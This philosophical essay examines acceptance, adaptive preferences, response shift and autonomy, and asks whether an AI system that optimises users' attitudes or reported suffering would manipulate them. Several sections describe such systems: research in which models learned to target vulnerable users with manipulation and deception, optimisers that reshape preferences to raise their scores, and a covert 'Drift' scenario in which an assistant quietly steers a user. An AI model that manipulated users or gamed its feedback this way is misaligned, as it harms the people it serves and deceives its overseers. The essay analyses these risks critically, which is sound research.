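The idea of adaptive preferences can itself do harm, because it gives outsiders a reason to disbelieve anyone who is happier than they expect. Disabled people often face this disbelief. In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54% of those with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Non-disabled people tend to find this surprising, and they can dismiss it by saying that disabled people have lowered their standards.

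Elizabeth Barnes rejects that explanation. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that being disabled in itself makes a person different, not worse off. Anyone who dismisses disabled people's contentment as adaptation has to assume that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute. Someone could use the same reasoning to dismiss the testimony of gay people who are glad to be gay in a society that makes their lives difficult. Disabled people also know more than their critics about what their lives are like.

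I think Barnes is right that contentment can't be evidence of a mistake. But her argument does little to weaken Sen's example of the deprived widows, because the evidence of their deprivation came from how widows were known to eat and live, not from their contentment. To say that someone's preferences have shrunk, we need similar facts about their options, such as what they could have had and whether they knew about it.

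Barnes also allows that a disability can have particular bad effects, and pain may be one of them. Many disabled people are content with their bodies but furious about buildings with no ramps. Outsiders who see only the contentment or only the anger will misunderstand what they have accepted. So if the woman in the warehouse says that she lives well with her pain, an assistant should not try to persuade her that she is worse off than she thinks. It also should not treat her contentment as proof that the lifting does her no harm.

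### Whether calming guilt prevents amends

So far the danger is hypothetical. People who stop minding something might do less about it, or they might have more energy to act. Experiments can test this by calming some people's feelings and comparing their actions with other people's.

The clearest evidence of a downside concerns guilt. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, 2022) reports eight experiments with more than 1,400 people. In the first, focused-breathing meditation made people feel less guilty. In later experiments, people in situations that would normally produce guilt were less willing to make amends if they had meditated. According to PsyPost's *Mindfulness meditation reduces prosocial reparative behaviors* (2022), the meditators allocated about 17% less to the person they had wronged and tended to write less sincere apologies.

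The reduction in guilt statistically accounted for the effect on amends, and in one experiment it did so over and above changes in other emotions. Hafenbrack told PsyPost that all emotions are partly a form of information, which people often ignore at their peril. That is consistent with the view that guilt is fitting after wrongdoing. The meditators were still responsible for the harm, but they felt less of the guilt that would have reminded them of it.

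These meditations were brief, and offering less compensation in an experiment is much less serious than abandoning an injured friend. Attending to the breath also differs from accepting guilt. Someone who accepted guilt in the therapeutic sense would let themselves feel it and consider what to do about it, and might apologise sooner. The experiments therefore show that a technique often taught alongside acceptance can weaken a useful feeling, which is slightly different from showing that acceptance does.

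In the final experiment, people who practised loving-kindness meditation made significantly more amends than those who focused on their breath, apparently because they thought more about others and felt more love. Hafenbrack recommends loving-kindness meditation for this reason. He had also reported in a 2020 paper that mindfulness *increases* helpful behaviour. The two findings are compatible if meditation makes people more helpful in general but weakens the kind of help that guilt motivates. The person they have wronged may then fare worse than a stranger.

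### Whether calming political anger prevents protest

The evidence on politics is more extensive but less clear. In *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2019) studied reappraisal among 1,552 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton. Reappraisal means changing how one thinks about a situation to make it less upsetting.

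In surveys after the election, people who reappraised more took less political action, such as protesting, donating or volunteering. In two other studies, people watched three minutes of news footage about Donald Trump. Those who were better at reappraising it felt less bad, but they also intended to take less political action (β = −0.28 and −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

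These results could mean that calm makes people passive, or that people who cared less about the election found it easier to calm down and had less wish to protest. To separate these explanations, Ford and colleagues ran two experiments with 600 people in all. They randomly assigned people either to reappraise a film about Trump's first hundred days, for example by telling themselves that in 20 years it would be "a blip", or to react naturally. Afterwards, everyone reported how much they intended to engage in eight kinds of political action by the end of the year, each scored from 0 to 11.

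| | First experiment: reappraisal | First experiment: natural reaction | Second experiment: reappraisal | Second experiment: natural reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion (1–7) | 3.71 | 4.22 | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| Intended political action (0–88) | 16.54 | 14.94 | 16.93 | 16.55 |

Reappraisal reduced negative emotion by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments but did not reduce intended action. People who reappraised intended to do slightly more, though the differences could easily be due to chance. A rough pooling of the two experiments gives an effect of about +0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to +0.24. So if this amount of calming reduces people's intentions to act at all, the reduction is probably less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

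Ford and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reappraisal can hinder action, based on an indirect effect in which reappraisal lowered negative emotion and people with less negative emotion intended to do less. Ford and colleagues suggest that something else cancelled this out, perhaps because some people resented being told to calm down and became more determined to act. That is possible, but the researchers randomised who reappraised, not how upset people were, so the link between being upset and wanting to act could still come from how much people already cared about politics.

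Research on climate change shows a similar pattern. *How to Deal With Negative Climate Emotions* (Hennemann, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Wenzel and colleagues in which people read about threatened bumblebees. Those who reappraised felt less guilt and fear and more hope than a control group, and the groups did not differ significantly in what they did about the threat. Yet people who were especially effective at reframing their own negative feelings were less likely to behave in environmentally friendly ways. In their own study of 274 people, including 75 climate activists, Hennemann and colleagues found no significant association between success at reappraisal and such behaviour. The activists reappraised pictures of fires and floods as well as the other participants did, but found it more difficult.

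More correlations point the other way. *Political Is Personal* (Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar, 2026) followed 1,188 people through five surveys during the 2024 US election. Successful emotion regulation predicted better well-being and weaker intentions to act. Like the earlier surveys, the study can't show that regulation caused either outcome, because the researchers did not control who regulated their emotions successfully.

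People who are good at calming themselves about politics often take less political action, but nobody has shown that calming people for a few minutes makes them do less. The guilt experiments, which assigned people at random, did find such an effect. This may be because an apology is a direct response to a feeling, while plans to vote, donate or march over the next six months depend on many other things. A few minutes in a laboratory also can't show the effects of years of practice.

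### Accepting a feeling and accepting a situation

Telling oneself that a presidency will be a blip also differs from acceptance, because it changes one's judgement of how bad things are. Acceptance is supposed to change only one's response to the feeling, so it might let people feel better without the political downside.

*The Political is Personal* (2023), a later project by some of the same researchers, tested this. In late 2019, during the first impeachment inquiry into Trump, people completed 12,790 daily surveys about whatever political event was on their minds. On days when they distracted themselves or reappraised successfully, they felt better but were very slightly less motivated to act. Successfully accepting their emotions was associated with better psychological well-being and had no detectable relationship with motivation.

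Accepting feelings about politics had no detectable relationship with negative emotion about politics either, though people who did so felt somewhat better in general. This result fits the original idea of taking an experience differently more closely than most of the pain studies did. If anger moves people to act, it may also explain why they stayed motivated, because those who accepted their anger still had it.

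In a final experiment, the researchers assigned 1,277 people to use reappraisal, distraction, acceptance or no strategy while watching a political clip. Here acceptance did lower anger, disgust, sadness and outrage, though not worry. By the same kind of indirect calculation that Ford and colleagues used, acceptance reduced action the least of the three strategies. It also seems to have calmed people the least, which may be why it reduced action less.

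In a survey of 1,164 American liberals in the year after the 2016 election, people who said they had tried to accept *the political situation*, instead of getting emotional about it, had signed petitions, contacted officials or joined rallies somewhat less often. This held after allowing for six other ways of coping. Ordinary reappraisal was unrelated to how often people did these things, so the survey failed to repeat the correlation that Ford and colleagues had found among students. The finding about acceptance is only a correlation, and the question mixed accepting the situation with not getting emotional. Still, it is what we would expect if acceptance differs from acquiescence, because accepting one's feelings about politics went with no detectable loss of motivation.

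Whether acceptance also frees people to act is much less certain. The Mind & Life Institute, which funds research on contemplative practice, has described a project built on the hypothesis that accepting emotions lets people harness them for collective action. In the diaries, however, acceptance left motivation roughly unchanged. Dolan (2024), in *People who desire to avoid negative emotions*, reports that the more people try to avoid feeling bad, the less likely they are to acknowledge systemic racism. This gives the hypothesis some indirect support. People who can tolerate the discomfort may be more willing to acknowledge the problem, which they usually have to do before they act on it.

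In interviews, 30 members of Extinction Rebellion and similar groups described both taking action in order to heal and healing in order to keep taking action. Several of these groups encourage their members to regulate their emotions so that they don't burn out. These people were already committed to a cause that calm could help them work for, so it would be rash to expect the same exercises to turn a contented bystander into a protester.

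Acceptance can also be worth having when it has no effect on action. QOSHE's *The People Who Never Made It to the Room* (2026), a column by an ACT trainer, describes a study of Black people who had experienced racial discrimination. Discrimination was associated with worse health, but the association was much weaker or absent among those who were relatively successful at accepting their emotions about it. The trainer stresses that this doesn't mean tolerating the discrimination, and the study's question was about accepting emotions. But the study measured health, not whether anyone complained, sued or organised. A person could be healthier for having accepted her anger and still be working for the same employer on the same terms.

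The natural advice is to accept what one can't change and act on what one can. In an early study of 74 people, those who followed something like this rule, reappraising more in uncontrollable situations than in controllable ones, had higher well-being. *Preregistered Direct Replication and Extension of “The Wisdom to Know the Difference”* repeated the study with 285 people and found no evidence for this link. The rule may still be right, since the reason to act on a harmful job is to stop the harm, whether or not acting makes anyone happier. But given this result, a developer who tracked only users' well-being might see no difference between an assistant that helped the woman finish her letter and one that helped her forget about it.

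## Attitudes as an objective for a system that optimises

Premise (4) is that a system should act where it can do most about what is bad for a person. Whether this is safe advice for a system that optimises depends on what goes into its score and how the system can change that score. The premise is sensible advice for a friend, who would notice if calming someone had become a substitute for taking them to a doctor. An optimising system is guided only by its score, so it will favour whatever improves the score most for the least effort.

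### A small model of suffering

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *u* be how unpleasant an experience is, from 0 to 10, and *a* how fully the person accepts it, from 0 to 1. Her suffering is then

*S* = *u*(1 − *a*)

If a patient's experience has an unpleasantness of *u* = 8 and her acceptance of it is *a* = 0.25, then *S* = 8 × 0.75 = 6. If she accepted it completely, *S* would be zero, because she would no longer mind it. A system can arrange a treatment that halves the unpleasantness, or talk with her in a way that raises her acceptance to 0.7.

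| Option | *u* | *a* | *S* | Fall in *S* | Cost | Fall per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Conversation | 8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Both | 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 11 | 0.44 |

The system will choose conversation because it lowers suffering more than treatment does, at a tenth of the cost. This is the right choice if the illness has no treatment. But the system would make the same choice if a treatment were available tomorrow, because the only facts about the illness in its formula are how it feels and how she takes it.

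The system may not go on to arrange the treatment. Once she has accepted her condition, the treatment lowers her suffering only from 2.4 to 1.2, so its measured value has dropped from 3 to 1.2, although it does as much for her body as before. Suppose the developers count each unit of cost as 0.2 points of suffering, so that the treatment costs the equivalent of 2 points. It was worth arranging before the conversation but is not afterwards. Treatment also lowers the measured value of conversation, from 3.6 to 1.8, but conversation costs so little that it remains worth having.

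Acceptance also makes the score a poor way to detect worsening illness. With *a* at 0.7, *S* can never exceed 3. If the illness went untreated and the unpleasantness rose to 10, the patient would still score half of what she scored at the start, and a clinic that called in everyone with a score above 4 would not call her in.

Some of this depends on multiplying the two quantities. If acceptance instead subtracted a fixed amount from the unpleasantness, treatment would be worth as much after the conversation as before it, but a patient who was both treated and accepting could have negative suffering. With *S* = *u* − 8*a*, which gives the same scores of 6 and 2.4 before and after the conversation, she would be at −1.6. The advantage of the cheap option doesn't depend on the formula, or much on how long the effects last. If the conversation wore off every year and the system had to repeat it,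 ten years of conversations would cost as much as the treatment and still give the lower score.

A defender of premise (4) can reply that the patient is better off with the conversation because 2.4 is less than 3. That would be true if *S* measured everything bad about her condition. But on the felt-quality view, her pain is as bad as before, since *u* is still 8. On any view, the illness may also do harm that a measure of suffering leaves out, such as shortening her life.

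### Suffering and reported suffering

A real system could not observe *S* and would have to rely on what people tell it. People can report less suffering because they are polite, tired of the question, or have learned that reporting distress leads to another breathing exercise. They can also answer sincerely but use the scale differently from before, which quality-of-life researchers call response shift.

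The term comes from education research. In 1979, Howard and colleagues found that people rated themselves as *more* dogmatic after a course meant to reduce dogmatism, although in interviews they described the course as beneficial. Howard's explanation was that the course had changed people's standards for what counted as dogmatic. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define response shift as any case in which a change in people's ratings is not fully explained by a change in the thing the ratings are supposed to measure. They describe three ways in which it can come about:

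- *Recalibration* is a change in a person's internal standards. Someone rates her chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Then she has an attack of renal colic, which gives her a new idea of the worst pain imaginable, and afterwards she rates the same back pain 3.
- *Reprioritisation* is a change in what matters to her. After a car crash that leaves her with permanent difficulty moving, friendships may count for more in her quality of life and physical abilities for less.
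- *Reconceptualisation* is a change in what she takes the word to mean. After an episode of depression, she may count exhaustion as part of her mental health, having previously thought of it as physical.

The drop from 5 to 3 is 40%. If a similar drop occurred for the patient in the model, her reported suffering would fall from 6 to 3.6 with no change in her unpleasantness or her acceptance. A system rewarded on reports would gain 2.4 points, most of what it would have gained by arranging the treatment. The system could also prompt this change without an event like a kidney stone. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 studies that used qualitative methods such as interviews, linked recalibration to patients' comparing themselves with people in poorer health or with their own earlier state. An assistant can offer such a comparison in one kind-sounding sentence.

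A cheaper treatment can also look better than it is if it changes patients' standards. *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* (Sawatzky, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical comparison between open heart-valve surgery and a less invasive procedure that costs more. If surgery is the greater ordeal and changes patients' standards more, they may report better health than their condition would suggest. An analyst who combined those reports with the lower price could wrongly recommend the surgery.

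In trials, response shift has mostly had modest effects. Sawatzky's group cites a 2006 meta-analysis of 19 studies that found generally small effects. In *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) reanalysed data from trials of therapy for insomnia, for depressive symptoms in people with diabetes, and for loss of meaning after cancer. They found signs of response shift in all the treated groups and some of the control groups, but correcting for it made only a marginal difference to the trials' results. But they also describe an earlier study in which recalibration had inflated the apparent benefit of therapy that students received from school counsellors.

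This is more reassuring about therapy than about an optimiser. The therapists in these trials gained nothing by shifting their patients' standards. A system that tries millions of conversations and repeats whatever raises the ratings would keep any phrase that shifted users' standards, even slightly, and nothing in its objective would distinguish these phrases from ones that helped.

Response shift is also hard to correct for when the target is an attitude. The usual method, Howard's "then-test", asks people after a course to rate how they were before it, so that their before and after ratings use the same standards. But Vanier and colleagues note that people who expect to have improved may remember their starting point as worse than it was. The introduction to *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* warns that researchers may be unable to tell whether patients have misjudged how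 well they would adapt or have changed how they use the scale. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* notes that one can argue that response shift in patients' ratings is not a problem at all, because it reflects adaptation and coping.

That argument has some force here, because acceptance training asks people to reconsider what matters to them. Someone who comes to care more about her friends and less about her back pain has reprioritised. This interferes with a doctor's attempt to measure pain, but it may be the change a system was built to produce if its aim is to reduce how much people mind their pain. So nobody can simply subtract response shift from the ratings and treat the remainder as the real improvement. The case for subtracting recalibration is clearer, since a person who has only learned to save the high numbers for kidney stones may mind her back pain as much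 as ever.

### Which self keeps the score

Even perfectly accurate reports would leave a problem, because a conversation that changes how a patient takes her illness also changes the standpoint from which she judges the conversation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that closely resembles the model above. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produces more of it than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice goes back to eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

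Standard methods of training represent what a person wants as a single reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number and does not change. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in. They write this state as *θ* and include in it anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. How much she minds her pain would be part of *θ*. The system's actions can change both the world and *θ*, so its total score over *n* days is

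*R*<sub>θ</sub>(day 1) + *R*<sub>θ</sub>(day 2) + … + *R*<sub>θ</sub>(day *n*)

and someone has to decide which *θ* to use for each day. Carroll and colleagues examine eight answers and find a serious drawback in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as she is each day | The score rewards turning her into someone easier to satisfy |
| The person as she is at the end | Objections she had along the way count for nothing |
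| The person as she was at the start | The system may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The person she would have become without the system | The system can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her badly |
| The person as she is each day, provided the system never alters her development | Often, only inaction is allowed |
| The person as she is now, ignoring the future | Quick forms of influence remain, and later costs are invisible |
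| One standpoint chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her for the worse |
| Every self she could become, all of whom must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often, only inaction passes |

Scoring each day by the person's evaluation on that day sounds the most natural, since the person living through that day is the one affected. In one of Carroll's examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob objects to it, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives every further exposure +100. By the third day the total is positive. A theorem in the paper generalises this for a simplified setting with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average daily score is higher after the change than it could be without it, and the system plans far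 enough ahead, every optimal plan includes changing her.

This matters for the woman with back pain, who may want to go on minding the ache until her employer gives her lighter work. Suppose she would regard being talked out of minding it as a harm worth 20 points on the day it happened. If accepting the ache then improved her score by 3.6 points a day, as it did for the patient in the model, the system would have made up the loss within six days. A stronger objection would only delay this. (Acceptance is not permanent, so the theorem doesn't apply to her exactly, but the sum works for as long as the change lasts.)

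If only the final evaluation counts, the system doesn't even have to make up the loss. According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this option, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Letting the woman's present self decide could protect her, but the same rule could harm Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that always deferred to his initial views would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. A system that defers to people's initial preferences may also still change them. Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that acts on this preference persuades him to become one. He hates the life, but the assistant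 keeps him at it because it still acts on his earlier preference.

The most cautious answer requires a plan to be at least as good as inaction from every standpoint the person could come to have. This gives a sensible result for the woman. Both her minding self and her accepting self would probably welcome the letter to her employer, whereas her minding self might reject the breathing exercise. But for Bob and many others, the only plan that passes is to do nothing. It is also unclear what counts as inaction when someone has just asked an assistant for help, since declining to answer could change how they feel too.

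Mathematics can't settle the choice, because whatever separates legitimate influence from manipulation has to come from outside the model. As the paper points out, a different story about the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. A meditation teacher and a propagandist both leave people approving of a change they would once have refused, and the same equations could describe both.

### Attempts to do better

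Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer checking 50 random conversations would find, on average, one with a vulnerable user. For a system that works on attitudes, the vulnerable users might be the people most easily persuaded that nothing can be done about their pain.

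One possible remedy is to limit how a system may change people, rather than look for a perfect score for it to optimise. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that some influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, and that the task is to govern it. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within certain limits, two of which are relevant here.

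The "inner coherence" limit caps the amount of conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values. The woman wants a quiet evening, but her goal of getting lighter work requires an unpleasant conversation with her manager. Getting the lighter work would end the conflict, but so would giving up on it, and giving up is easier. The "reflective endorsement" limit caps how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back from the end. This has the same weakness as Carroll's final evaluation, because a system that has made her more accepting has also changed how she judges the outcome. Kanwal and Tran intend these limits to work alongside others, including protection against manipulation and a requirement that people's values rest on good information. In her case, most of the protection would have to come from those other limits.

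The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise between selves, in which a person whose values change weighs up the values of her past, present and expected future selves. This is fairer than letting one of them decide everything, but a system that can influence which future self to expect can influence part of the result. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines why people's moral preferences shift. If someone changed her answer because she had thought harder, an AI should probably follow the later answer, but not if she had stopped paying attention to the information she was given. This is a good test in principle, but to apply it to acceptance, a developer would have to know whether the woman has understood something about her pain or has merely grown tired of objecting to it.

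Freezing people's values is not a solution. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that gradually updates an estimate of its user's values and pulls the user back towards that estimate. Suppose the assistant puts a woman's acceptance of her condition at 0.7, and then a new treatment gives her good reason to be less accepting, so she drops to 0.3. If the assistant corrects a tenth of the error at each step, its next estimate is 0.66, and it keeps drawing her towards a resignation she no longer feels. The paper is mathematical and contains no measurements of real users, but it identifies a risk that any assistant with a long memory could pull its user back towards outdated values.

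Another proposal is to judge assistants by their later effects on users. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. They suggest asking volunteers days or weeks after a conversation about outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards their goals, first to evaluate the system and perhaps eventually to train it. In their example, someone keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting each time, but over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation.

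Waiting longer before measuring would help in the case of the model's patient if her untreated illness eventually made her worse. But some of these measures, such as regret, are themselves attitudes. A person who has learned to accept things will probably report less regret whether or not the assistant served her well. Progress towards goals is a better measure, as long as she had those goals before the conversations began.

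Long-term measurement is also slow and difficult. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) notes that diaries and panel studies are hard to run at scale, and that too many other things influence people's lives for researchers to trace an outcome to a particular behaviour of the model. It gives the example of recommender systems, whose makers moved from counting clicks to measuring long-term value and then mostly measured whether users kept coming back. The paper also warns that people might become "emotionally pacified" in conversations tailored to them, and that societies could lose some of the shared feeling that moves people to act together. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but it describes a harm that no individual's score would show, even one taken years later.

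### Felt experience and preferences can be gamed too

These objections count against attitudes in particular only if the alternatives are safer. If a system aims only to make experiences less unpleasant, conversation is worth nothing for the patient in the model, because it leaves *u* at 8, and treatment is worth 4. A sedative that brings *u* down to 1 at a cost of 2 would beat the treatment. It would also beat conversation on the original measure, with *S* at 0.75. Sedation can be the right choice for someone who is dying in agony, but a system scored this way would also choose it for someone with forty years to live.

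In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He thought we would have good reason not to plug in, because we want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them. Some philosophers reply that people may be reluctant simply because they are attached to the lives they already have. Either way, a system that optimises only for how life feels has no basis for ranking real life above the tank. A system that optimises only for acceptance has no basis for it either, because a contented person in the tank doesn't mind anything.

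Pain can also be part of something good. Anderson and colleagues mention women who are extremely happy while in labour and athletes who are proud of a painful personal best. A system that minimised unpleasantness would spoil the athlete's experience. Including attitudes in its target would prevent this, which is a real advantage.

Satisfying preferences keeps anyone who prefers real life out of the tank, but preferences can change too, as Alice's and Bob's did. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses "preference laundering" to describe a system gradually working its own objectives into what its users want. The preferences people state also depend on how they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers asked people to compare paths through a simulated environment.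 They reworded the question "Which path do you prefer?" in two ways, each favouring a different theory of how people choose. The answers moved towards the favoured theory, though the effect of one wording was not statistically significant.

### Comparing the targets

The targets differ in how easily an assistant can change them by talking, how well anyone else can check the change, and how easily it can be undone. The ratings in this table are judgements, and the evidence on reversibility is limited.

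| Target | How cheaply words can change it | How well others can check it | How reversible the change is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported suffering | Very cheaply; a comparison may be enough | The number is easy to record, but not what lies behind it | Unclear; the person may not remember how she used the scale before |
| Minding | Cheaply | Mainly by asking the person whose attitude has changed | Partly; acceptance gained in therapy tends to shrink over months |
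| Unpleasantness | Moderately cheaply for brief pains; drugs can do much more | By ratings, with some help from brain scans of groups | A sedative wears off, but dependence on it may not |
| Preferences | Cheaply if they are weak or uncertain | By choices as well as words, though a system can influence both | Variable; some persuasion lasts for months |
| The cause of the distress | Slowly, and usually only if someone else acts | Often well, from an examination or a work rota | Variable; an employer can restore old duties, but surgery may be permanent |

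In an experiment that Tomašev and colleagues cite, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Those people presumably ended up with more accurate beliefs, so lasting influence isn't always bad. But it means a developer can't count on the effects of a mistake fading on their own.

Attitudes are an awkward target because they are both easy to change and hard to check. A sedative is a crude way to game a score, but a conversational assistant can't administer one, and a doctor or pharmacist would usually have to agree. The assistant can change how much someone minds her pain without involving anyone else, and the main witness is the person it has just persuaded. Changes to the causes of pain are harder to fake. If the assistant reports that the woman now has lighter duties, her manager can confirm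 it, and she can feel whether her back is under less strain.

Causes would also be a poor target on their own. A system that counted only cures and new job descriptions as successes would have nothing to offer someone with incurable pain, and it might push people through treatments they didn't want. But the comparison does undermine the argument from premise (4) for putting attitudes first, which was that a conversation is quick, cheap and needs nobody's permission. A system that optimises would keep choosing conversation for the same reasons, even after a treatment had become available.

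## Autonomy: what separates help with an attitude from manipulation

Premise (5), that acting on a person's attitudes can respect her autonomy (her ability to live by judgements and values that are her own), is plausible for a meditation course. But an assistant that talks with her every evening could also change her attitude in ways that look nothing like a course. Suppose the woman with back pain comes to mind her ache much less, going from 80 to 30 on a 100-point scale. This could happen in any of four ways:

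- *Request.* She asks the assistant to teach her to accept the pain, and it does.
- *Offer.* She asks only for help. The assistant suggests acceptance exercises, explains what they can and can't do, and she decides to try them.
- *Drift.* She asks only for help. Over two months, the assistant changes how it talks to her without saying so. It replies warmly when she sounds calm and briefly when she complains, mentions people whose backs are worse, and stops bringing up the letter to her employer. Everything it tells her is true.
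- *Thanks.* The same thing happens as in *Drift*, but she later finds out what the assistant did and is grateful.

She ends up with the same score in each case, and perhaps with the same attitude. If *Drift* is worse than *Request*, as most people would probably think, the reason must be what she thinks of her new attitude or how she came to have it.

### Whose attitude it is

Harry Frankfurt's account concerns whether a person wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. Pomona College's notes describe his example of three drug addicts. The first hates his craving and takes the drug against his will. The second never considers whether he wants the craving. The third is delighted with his craving, and Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, even though he would have the craving whatever he thought of it.

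If we extend this to attitudes, the woman's acceptance of her pain is her own when she wants to accept it. She clearly wants to in *Request*, and in *Offer* she wants to if she keeps up the exercises because she likes their effect on her. In *Drift* she hasn't noticed the change, so she resembles the addict who never considers the matter. In *Thanks* she has noticed the change and approves of it, so her acceptance is as much her own as in *Request*.

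That last verdict is hard to believe, but it follows from Frankfurt's account, on which acting freely depends only on how a person's mind is arranged now. Frankfurt accepted this. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) quotes him as allowing that someone else may be responsible for a person's having free will. It also retells a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele about Beth, who has worked for years to become kind. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with a cruel man's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, which surprises her. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits everything she now values, and kills him. On Frankfurt's account she acts freely, but many people who hear the story think she doesn't.

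John Christman starts from theories like Frankfurt's and adds a requirement about how a person acquired her beliefs and desires (Quante, 2012, *Autonomous by default*). *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) quotes his central condition, that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Christman also requires that nothing inhibited her self-reflection, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

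The woman passes this test in *Request*, since she watches her attitude change and doesn't resist. She probably fails it in *Drift*. She wanted to keep minding the ache until her employer gave her lighter work, so she would have objected if she had seen the assistant's replies to her complaints getting shorter each week. Another woman might have let it continue. The same treatment could therefore respect one person's autonomy and violate another's. The assistant can't tell which without asking, and asking would make the case different from *Drift*.

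The gratitude she feels in the third month of *Thanks* doesn't change this verdict. Christman's test is whether she would have resisted in the first month.

In *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, the philosopher Wayne Sumner (1996) ties welfare closely to happiness or satisfaction with one's life, but he counts satisfaction only if it is authentic, which requires it to be informed and autonomous. This affects premise (4) as well as premise (5), because an assistant that produced inauthentic contentment might not have done the woman any good.

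Sumner counts information as relevant if having it would change how a person feels about their life. Suppose her employer gives lighter duties to anyone who brings a doctor's note, and she doesn't know this. If finding out would make her dissatisfied with packing orders, her current contentment is uninformed. Even *Request* can fail this test. She may have asked for acceptance training only because she believed nothing else was available. An assistant that simply did as she asked would then have respected her wishes without correcting her mistake.

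### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an especially influential view comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. As expected, *Drift* and *Thanks* count as manipulation under this definition and *Request* and *Offer* don't, because the assistant hides its influence only in the first two.

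However, some manipulation is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows the example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father spends a weekend telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk's own example is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts.

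Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that someone who sees an influence and gives in to it has only been moved by bad reasons. Klenk also objects that, on this view, an attempt at manipulation stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it, so whether it happened depends on how alert the victim was. He worries that governments would then prefer educating the public to restraining manipulators. An assistant's makers could likewise add a line to the settings page saying it may adjust its tone to help users feel calmer. That would make the influence in *Drift* easier to discover, but if people respond like Zaire, it might work just as well on those who had read the notice.

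A second family of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides subliminal messages. It doesn't cover *Drift*, where the woman thinks about everything the assistant tells her. A looser reading covers any influence that works other than by giving reasons, which is far too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic warnings about texting while driving, and dressing up for a date, as examples of such influence. Acceptance exercises would count too, since attending to an ache for ten minutes doesn't give anyone a new argument for minding it less. An assistant that taught the woman these exercises at her own request would then be manipulating her, which can't be right.

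Massimo Renzo's version is more promising. He thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to the reasons she has. This fits *Drift*, where she forgets the letter although her reason for sending it is as strong as ever. But it is hard to decide which reasons count. She has reason to protect her back and to sleep tonight, and calming her may help her act on one reason and forget the other.

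Klenk himself sees manipulation as careless influence. In his definition, one party manipulates another if it aims to get her to do, think or feel something and disregards whether its method reveals to her any reasons for doing so. A parent or a well-meaning official often knows excellent reasons but chooses a method because it works, whether or not it makes those reasons clear. Klenk counts this as manipulation, though he suspects that it is often permissible, for example with young children.

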